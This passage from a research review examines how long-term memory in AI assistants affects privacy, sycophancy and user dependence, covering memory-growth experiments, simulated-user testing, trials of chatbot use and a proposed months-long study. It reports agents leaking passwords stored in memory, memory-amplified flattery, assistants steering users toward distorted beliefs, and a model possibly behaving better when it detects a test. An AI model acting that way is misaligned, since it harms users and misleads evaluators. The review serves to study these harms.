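The judge model is a bigger problem. When a person checked a sample of its verdicts, it had missed no failures due to memory, but only 81 of the 161 it reported were real. For the registrar's office, fewer than a third were real. The true rates could be well under half of those reported. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these false alarms raise every point on the curve equally and so can't create a trend. That is plausible for most of them, but in some the judge mistook a person's own records for someone else's, and this mistake could become more common as a store holds more records. Checking the judge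 separately at each stage of growth would show whether it does. Without that check, the Enron results still give some support for the trend, because it also appeared there, and the judge almost always agreed with the human about whether an answer was unsafe.

A further experiment used a program instead of a judge to check for failures. The researchers tested agents that run on a user's computer and keep notes in plain text files. Each agent had a note describing a routine task that would expose a password, and the researchers replaced the passwords with unique strings that the program could search for. They then padded the memory with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless developer work. Failures increased with the padding in all seven combinations of model and software, and no agent flagged the danger. The experiment used only 20 tasks, so GPT-5.4's highest failure rates on the two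 platforms, 10% and 30%, represent two tasks and six tasks. Still, the dangerous note was the same throughout, so the added memory seems to have made the agents less careful with it.

These are failures of privacy, authority and accuracy. An office assistant stores records about many people, while a personal assistant stores records mostly about one, so some of the leaks have no close equivalent in ChatGPT or Claude. The study shows that harmless material can become harmful as it accumulates, but not that flattery or dependence grows in the same way.

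### Fitting weeks into hours

The time between two chats affects a model only through the dates in its input and any changes the software makes to the memory store. A tester can therefore run Thursday's chat a second after Monday's, provided the dates are right and the software has finished its work. Bensal and colleagues waited for each product to finish extracting notes before they asked the question. If a system rewrites its summary every 24 hours, the tester also has to move the software's clock forward, because otherwise a simulated year would pass without a rewrite.

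If a simulated user has 200 chats in a year, each with five exchanges, and each exchange takes 20 seconds, simulating the year takes about five and a half hours. Hundreds of these simulations can run at once.

A model that plays the user can react to each answer, but its reactions depend on the instructions it was given. In Bensal and colleagues' experiment, Mem0's failure rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the simulated user was willing to admit a mistake. A developer testing the same model and memory software could therefore report a fairly safe product or a dangerous one, depending on how readily the developer assumed users accept correction.

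Simulated users can also sound unrealistic. Bensal and colleagues asked paid reviewers to rate 50 conversations from each group separately, and gave another set of reviewers real chats for comparison. Most reviewers found 90% of the science conversations at least partly realistic, compared with 76% of the moral ones and 94% of the real chats. A stricter measure was the share of conversations that at least one of four reviewers called very realistic: 38% for science, 82% for moral and 96% for real chats. The reviewers often disagreed about individual conversations. They also saw only one short chat at a time, and a year of chats from the same simulated person could seem far less natural than any one of them.

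Pulipaka and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their invented memory stores, which may lack the ambiguity and disorder of a real history. Real users drop subjects, contradict themselves and ask questions on other people's behalf. They also change for reasons that never appear in a chat. A simulated user gets a new job because the tester scripted it, and she will probably mention it clearly.

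### A multi-session test before launch

With these methods, a developer could test a memory feature before any user receives it. The test might start with 200 simulated users, each with a job, a family, some opinions and a list of events for the year. Some would correct the assistant readily, some would go along with whatever it said, and the rest would fall in between. The developer should base the simulated users' habits on chats from people who have agreed to share them.

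The developer would run each simulated user through the same year of events twice, once with memory on and once with it off. It would copy the memory store after one week, five weeks, three months, six months and a year. Using each copy, it would then ask the assistant the same 40 questions three times, without letting the questions change the store.

Ten questions would need a memory for a good answer, and ten would be unrelated to anything stored. Ten would concern subjects on which the user holds a mistaken or one-sided view, and ten would come from someone in distress or relying heavily on the assistant. Half of each group should come from ordinary requests and half from cases that caused trouble in a pilot. The developer should score the two halves separately so that it can tell common problems from ones it had searched for.

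| What the model receives with each question | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| The store from the year with memory on | How the feature behaves as users would get it |
| A store built afterwards from the chats of the year with memory off | The effect of accumulation, without feedback from remembered answers |
| Another user's store of the same age | The effect of having any memories at all |
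| An empty store | Failures that the question causes by itself |

The difference between the top two rows would show how much the assistant's use of memory had changed what the user said and what the software then stored. If the results were the same, the developer could use recorded chats for later tests, which are cheaper and easier to repeat. If they differed, the simulated users' reactions had affected the results, and the developer would need to closely examine how it had chosen them.

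Graders shouldn't know which memory store an answer came from. When they score flattery, they also shouldn't see the user's stored opinions, because PersistBench's judge may have mistaken coincidence for agreement. People should check a sample of the grades for each store age. The developer should decide in advance how large an increase between one week and one year would delay the release. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that safety assessments report measurements over time, under realistic conditions.

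The simulated years would take 400,000 assistant replies, and the questions another 368,000 if the developer asks each of the 40 questions 200 times with an empty store. At assumed prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, all these replies would cost about $8,500 if the model read 3,000 tokens and wrote 500 for each one. Simulated users, graders and memory software might triple that to around $25,000. If three specialists each spent three minutes per answer on 2,000 of the answers, their 300 hours would cost $30,000 at $100 an hour. Engineers' time would add to this, but these are small sums for companies of this size.

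Saving a copy of each store also avoids reprocessing the same messages. Al-Tawaha and colleagues emptied the memory and replayed the stream from the beginning for every snapshot. For 20 snapshots of a 4,000-message stream, their method processes 42,000 messages per design, compared with 4,000 if copies are saved. A developer can also reuse the copies to test its next model before an upgrade.

The test could still miss rare harms. If a problem affects one user in 100, there is about a 13% chance that none of the 200 simulated users would have it (0.99^200). Adding simulated users would help only if they include the kind of person at risk. A model might also behave better with simulated users than with real people if it detects that it is being tested.

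The results for feedback would be a range, because the developer wouldn't yet know which simulated users real people resemble. Dependence is even harder to test. A tester can instruct a simulated user to come back every evening, but can't learn whether those conversations would replace calls to a sister, for example, because the simulated user has no real relationships.

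## What happens to people over weeks of use

Only studies of real people can show whether chats with an assistant replace calls to family. Two large trials have followed people through four weeks of regular conversations, and both point to changes that a single session couldn't have revealed. Only one trial randomly assigned whether the assistant had memory, and memory made little difference in that trial.

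### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers gave US adults new ChatGPT accounts and asked them to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, problematic use, and emotional dependence on the chatbot, with statements such as "I always need the chatbot to be available".

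People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent on it and less in contact with others at the end of the month, after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The differences were small. For each extra standard deviation of daily use, dependence was about 0.10 points higher on a five-point scale and loneliness was 0.03 points higher on a four-point scale. Most participants used ChatGPT little more than the study required, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, while the heaviest user averaged almost 28.

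The researchers didn't assign usage time, so these results can't show that longer use caused the changes. People who had less contact with others at the start tended to use ChatGPT slightly more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the small overall drops in loneliness and social contact could have come from the holidays or the season.

Two features of the design may also have hidden some effects. The researchers first measured dependence at the end of week one, so any increase during that week became part of the starting level. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled finished. The researchers excluded anyone who skipped the daily task three days in a row or averaged fewer than ten messages per session, which left mostly people willing to keep chatting.

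According to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), memory was on in both the text and voice conditions, so the trial did not compare people with and without memory. The papers came out before ChatGPT began drawing on all past chats in April 2025, so the trial probably used the older system of saved memories. Phang and colleagues suggest that a future trial could require or forbid some participants to use personalization features such as memory.

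### A trial that randomized memory

Researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute varied AI memory in a four-week study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday, and about 90% completed the study.

The trial focused mainly on "relationship-seeking" behavior, such as expressing emotions, claiming to have had human experiences and showing a personal interest in the user. The researchers adjusted this behavior in an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, using a steering vector, which is a fixed pattern of numbers. They added it to the model's internal calculations to make the model warmer or subtracted it to make the model colder. Each participant talked to the model at one of five settings, about either emotional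 topics or UK policy.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A developer who relied on first impressions would have greatly overestimated how much people would enjoy the relationship-seeking versions a month later.

Other effects lasted or grew. People with the warmer versions were about 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and they were more likely to say they would seek AI companionship. Sadness rose in all groups, though mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. People who discussed emotional topics started out 7 points more reliant on the assistant than those who discussed policy, and the gap widened to 10 points by week four. The month of warmer conversations had no measurable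 effect on emotional or social health.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to like the assistant less but felt sadder to part from it, a pattern they treat as a sign of dependence. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The threshold for a case was much lower than for clinical addiction, because the main analysis counted even slight trends in these directions.

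A second trial gave 1,506 people a single session and questioned them again about a month later. One conversation with a relationship-seeking model did not detectably change their belief that AI is really conscious, whereas a month of conversations in the first trial raised it by about 5 points. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to one trial or the other, but each trial had its own randomized comparison of warmer and colder models. The results are therefore good evidence that some effects need repeated exposure.

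### The effect of memory itself

To test memory, Kirk and colleagues randomly divided the people who had at least one session into groups of 999 and 997. In the memory group, GPT-4o summarized each conversation, and from the second day on the software added these summaries to the assistant's instructions. The summaries covered the user's facts, preferences and emotions, the advice the assistant had given, and anything it had said about itself. Daily summaries were combined into weekly ones, so the system resembled background synthesis in a commercial assistant.

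People clearly noticed the memory feature. When asked whether the assistant seemed to remember earlier conversations, people whose assistant had memory gave an average rating of 84 out of 100, compared with 33 among those whose assistant did not. But memory had no significant effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the assistant, or on their emotional and social health.

It did have two small effects on how people saw AI. They placed the assistant 3 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, and rated AI assistants about 4.5 points more conscious-seeming. The corresponding effects of relationship-seeking behavior were about 14 and 11 points. The shift toward "friend" appears to have happened early, since these perceptions had formed by the first weekly survey and then stayed fairly stable.

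This trial is the best evidence so far on how memory affects people, and it suggests that memory has no large average effects within a month. About 900 people finished in each group, so the trial would probably have detected a change in emotional health of a tenth of a standard deviation.

It is much less informative about rare harms. If memory had lowered the emotional health of one person in 100 by a full standard deviation, the group average would have fallen by only 0.01 standard deviations.

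Four weeks of short chats also add up to only two or three hours of conversation. The half of the group who discussed policy may have told the assistant little about themselves, and the main statistical model has no term to test whether memory mattered more in emotional conversations than in political ones. Kirk and colleagues suggest the results were also weak because a friendly assistant can seem to know the user without any memory. Among people whose assistant had no memory, those with relationship-seeking models still rated it 13 points more personalized.

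The published results also don't show whether the assistant's answers became more flattering, because they cover only people's feelings and beliefs. The researchers ran weekly tasks in which the assistant discussed moral dilemmas and charitable donations, but left those results for another paper. The published measures could miss a gradual decline in the assistant's advice, since slightly worse advice each week wouldn't necessarily make users lonelier or less fond of the assistant.

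### Later studies

*MEM-STRESS*, a field study from November 2026, compared two groups using a chatbot for stress management. In one group, the chatbot remembered measurements from a wearable ring. People in this group wrote more about their bodies than the other group did, with a medium-sized difference, but the groups did not differ significantly in how many words they used for distress or emotion. About 41% of the memory group praised the memory or the use of their data.

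One participant complained that the chatbot told him he had slept badly when he had slept well and the ring had given him a high score. The ring also logged some runs as swimming. As with the laptop buyer's false entry, a wrong record led to a confident answer, but these users knew enough to notice. Both groups wanted the chatbot to remember more of their conversations, so the study mostly tests memory of sensor data and can't show what storing past chats would do.

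A much longer study, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Its main conclusion is that sustained companionship predicts lower wellbeing through less contact with other people.

A year is long enough for slow effects to appear, and surveying the same people twice is better than comparing light and heavy users once. The researchers sensibly counted the 108 people who no longer used chatbots as having zero use, and the results were consistent when they repeated the analysis without them. But they did not randomly assign people to use chatbots for companionship. Someone whose marriage ended during the year might have talked to friends less, used Character.AI more and felt worse, all because of the divorce. The researchers adjusted statistically for who failed to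 return, but 63% did not return, so the result depends heavily on that adjustment. The survey compared amounts and kinds of use, and did not isolate the effect of memory.

### 1.5 million Claude conversations

Trials include only a small share of the people who use assistants, so companies can also look for problems in ordinary conversations. Anthropic analyzed about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment". It defines this as a user coming to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their own values.

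Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit her job. Claude might give her false ideas about how well she would suit other roles, lead her to put salary above the creative work she cares about, or write a cover letter that misrepresents her motives and that she sends unchanged.

Researchers can seldom tell from a conversation what the user did afterward, so Anthropic measured disempowerment potential, which is whether the exchange was the kind that could lead to these results. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation from "none" to "severe", and the researchers checked the ratings against human labels.

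| Potential for | Severe cases | Approximate number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1,150 |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | 700 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 | 250 |

Mild cases were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Severe attachment to Claude appeared in about 1 in 1,200 conversations, and severe reliance in 1 in 2,500. In the most typical cases, users asked for a verdict or a script and accepted it with little resistance, so Claude went along with them more often than it pushed them.

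In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got more thumbs-ups than average. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's judgments or scripts, and these users often regretted it. But people who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favorably. This is more direct evidence that approval ratings can miss harm, because the most badly misled users may be the least likely to complain.

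Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't identify the cause. Users may have changed, or they may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Better models may also have led to fewer complaints about simple errors, so that emotional conversations made up a larger share of the ratings. Claude's memory summary probably doesn't explain most of the rise, since it reached individual subscribers only in October 2025.

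For the same reason, most of the December sample probably came from people without that summary, which free users didn't have yet. The sample could serve as a rough baseline. Anthropic could run the same analysis on a week in December 2026, when memory is on by default, to see whether the rates had risen. New models and new users would complicate the comparison, but Anthropic could partly account for them by also comparing people with memory on and off in the same week.

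The analysis also assesses each conversation separately and reports rates per conversation, a limitation that matters more for memory. The 1,150 severe cases of distorted belief could involve 1,150 people once or a smaller number repeatedly. The analysis also can't detect harm spread over several chats, as in the laptop story. Anthropic acknowledges that its current safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges, and calls for studies of users, analysis across sessions and randomized trials.

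### Usage data for outside researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of a pilot that let three outside groups study how people use Claude: one lab at Stanford, one at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the procedure. Each group wrote questions, and Claude answered them for a sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers received only totals and descriptions of groups of similar conversations.

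The partners chose their own questions and could publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. It removed or redacted material covering 3–4% of the conversations in each study's open-ended results.

But the partners couldn't follow anyone over time, because each study used a separate random sample and no outsider saw an individual conversation. Anthropic mentions research that follows people over time only as something that would make it reconsider its privacy analysis. The concern is reasonable, because a year of one person's chats about her town, job and illness could identify her even without her name.

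Anthropic also warns that Claude will give an answer even without good evidence if the question requires one. For example, if asked for each user's attitude toward running, Claude might conclude that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running because he prefers sitting down. A study of dependence would have the same problem if it didn't allow the answer "no sign of dependence".

The lack of a link between one person's conversations is more a matter of policy than technology. Anthropic's system must be able to tell which conversations belong to the same account, because it requires each published group to include a minimum number of accounts. OpenAI has already tracked individuals this way in a study by Phang and colleagues, which followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. Software labeled each conversation for signs such as seeking emotional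 support and attached the labels to an internal user number. The study did not store what people had said.

For most of these users, the emotional signs stayed level or became less common, but they increased for a small group. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in people's lives had caused the changes. They also compared users who had written custom instructions with those who hadn't, and found no meaningful difference in how common the signs were. It would be easy to make the same comparison for memory, though people who leave memory on may differ in other ways from those who turn it off.

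### Press reports and a lawsuit

OpenAI's tracking of heavy users recorded only labels for each conversation, whereas individual cases can describe months of one person's life in detail. *Anthropic’s Claude AI can now automatically ‘remember’ past chats*, a September 2025 news article, mentions an August New York Times report that linked ChatGPT's memory across chats to an increase in reports of delusional conversations.

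That link is plausible, since a user whose old theories carry over into a new chat gets less of a fresh start. But other things happened at the same time. ChatGPT began drawing on all past chats on April 10, 2025, between the releases of the two overly flattering versions of GPT-4o, and growing press attention may also have led more people to come forward.

OpenAI could separate some of these causes by comparing paying users with similar free users. Paying users got the new memory about eight weeks before free users got a lighter version, while the flattering versions were the default for everyone. If memory was responsible, signs of delusion should have risen more among paying users during those eight weeks. Cases from news reports, including the nearly 50 mental health crises the Times later identified, can't be used for this comparison because they leave out people who had no problem.

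OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though not broadly as far as it knew. That statement is somewhat closer to a finding.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that design features including ChatGPT's lasting memory of personal details encouraged him to depend on it. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

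The allegation and the reply are the two sides' arguments, not court findings. The case is also limited as evidence about newer systems, because Adam Raine died one day after OpenAI began releasing memory drawn from all past chats. The memory at issue must therefore be mainly the older saved memories.

A case like this could still provide better evidence than a news report, because a court can order a company to hand over chat logs and stored memories. If the company still had the model the person used, an expert could run the user's messages through it with and without those memories, several times each, and compare the answers. That would test whether memory had changed what the assistant wrote, but it would not show what the person would have done after reading a different answer.

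### What the evidence can establish about memory

| Evidence | Time covered for one person | Memory on and off compared? | What it can establish about memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues' trial | 28 days | No | No separate effect of memory |
| Kirk and colleagues' trial | Four weeks | Yes, at random | Average effects on people within a month |
| OpenAI's heavy users | Up to three months | No | Changes while memory was available, without their cause |
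| Anthropic's 1.5 million conversations | One conversation | No | How often worrying exchanges occur, as a baseline |
| Press reports and lawsuits | Sometimes months | No | Possible harms that a trial should look for |

There is some evidence that memory makes an assistant friendlier, that people grow attached, and that a few come to serious harm. But the evidence for each step comes from different people, assistants and kinds of memory, so it doesn't establish that one leads to the next. In the only large trial that tested memory directly, the increase in friendliness was small, and the researchers describe memory's effects as mostly null.

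The null results don't show that heavy use is harmless either. OpenAI and MIT found the worst scores among the heaviest users, and the people in the press reports often talked to ChatGPT for hours a day. A trial with ten-minute chats about set topics includes hardly anyone who uses a chatbot that much.

### A trial of several months

The missing study would randomly assign people to different memory settings, let them use the assistant as they normally do, and run long enough for the memory store to fill. For example, researchers could recruit 6,000 adults who already use an AI assistant, give each a new account and follow them for six months. A third of the accounts would have no memory, a third would have only saved memories, and a third would have saved memories and also draw on all past chats.

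Researchers should measure loneliness, dependence and contact with others before turning on the memory feature for anyone, which would avoid the problem with the first week in the MIT and OpenAI trial. They should also recruit more heavy users and lonely people than a random sample would include, because an average over mostly light users could hide an effect on these groups. They could then weight the results to match the general user population.

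Every month, the researchers would also copy each participant's memory store and ask the assistant a fixed set of questions, as in the experiments on growing stores. They could then compare changes in the answers with changes in the participants, as measured by the questionnaires. If the answers became more flattering in month two and dependence rose in month four, the researchers would have a much better idea of how the harm develops.

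Keeping people in the trial would be hard but possible. Only 39% of participants finished the MIT and OpenAI trial. About 90% finished the trial by Kirk and colleagues, who paid participants by the hour, added bonuses for completed weeks and let them miss one session a week. A trial without a daily task should be easier to finish. The researchers should keep sending questionnaires to people who stop using the assistant.

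Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial received $100 each for four weeks. At that rate, a six-month trial would cost about $650 per person, or $3.9 million for 6,000 people, plus staff and computing. That would be a large expense for a university but a small one for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing, which rules out a secret A/B test. But people who agree may be less vulnerable than those who don't, and participants will notice which group they're in. Those who know that the assistant remembers them may feel closer to it because they expect to. Comparing the two kinds of memory would reduce this problem, because both groups would know that the assistant remembers something.

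Researchers also have to decide whether to admit people with a history of psychosis or suicidal thoughts. Excluding them protects them from possible harm but leaves out the people for whom the result matters most. One argument for including them is that such people already use assistants with memory on by default, without anyone watching for problems. A trial could protect them better than ordinary use does, with clinicians on call, regular checks and rules for stopping early. Still, researchers are more responsible for what they assign to people than for what people choose themselves, so an ethics board might allow only milder cases.

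Ending the trial needs care too. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at parting rose in the final week, and 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the assistant even though it took extra time. People who have built up six months of memories should be able to keep them or move them to another service.

Most of the commercial obstacles involve the company giving up control. It would have to share copies of memory stores, withhold a feature from some participants for six months, and let outsiders publish results that could help a competitor or a plaintiff. It would also want to replace the model during the trial, which would make the results harder to apply to any one product. Anthropic's agreements with its pilot partners would be a good starting point because they already protect inconvenient findings.

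Outside researchers could also run a simpler version. They could randomly assign volunteers to keep memory on or off in their own accounts, pay them to answer monthly questionnaires, and check donated chat histories for new memory entries, as Dash and colleagues did for ChatGPT. Some volunteers would change the setting anyway, and the researchers couldn't choose the model or see everything in the memory store. But the researchers would need permission only from the volunteers and an ethics board.
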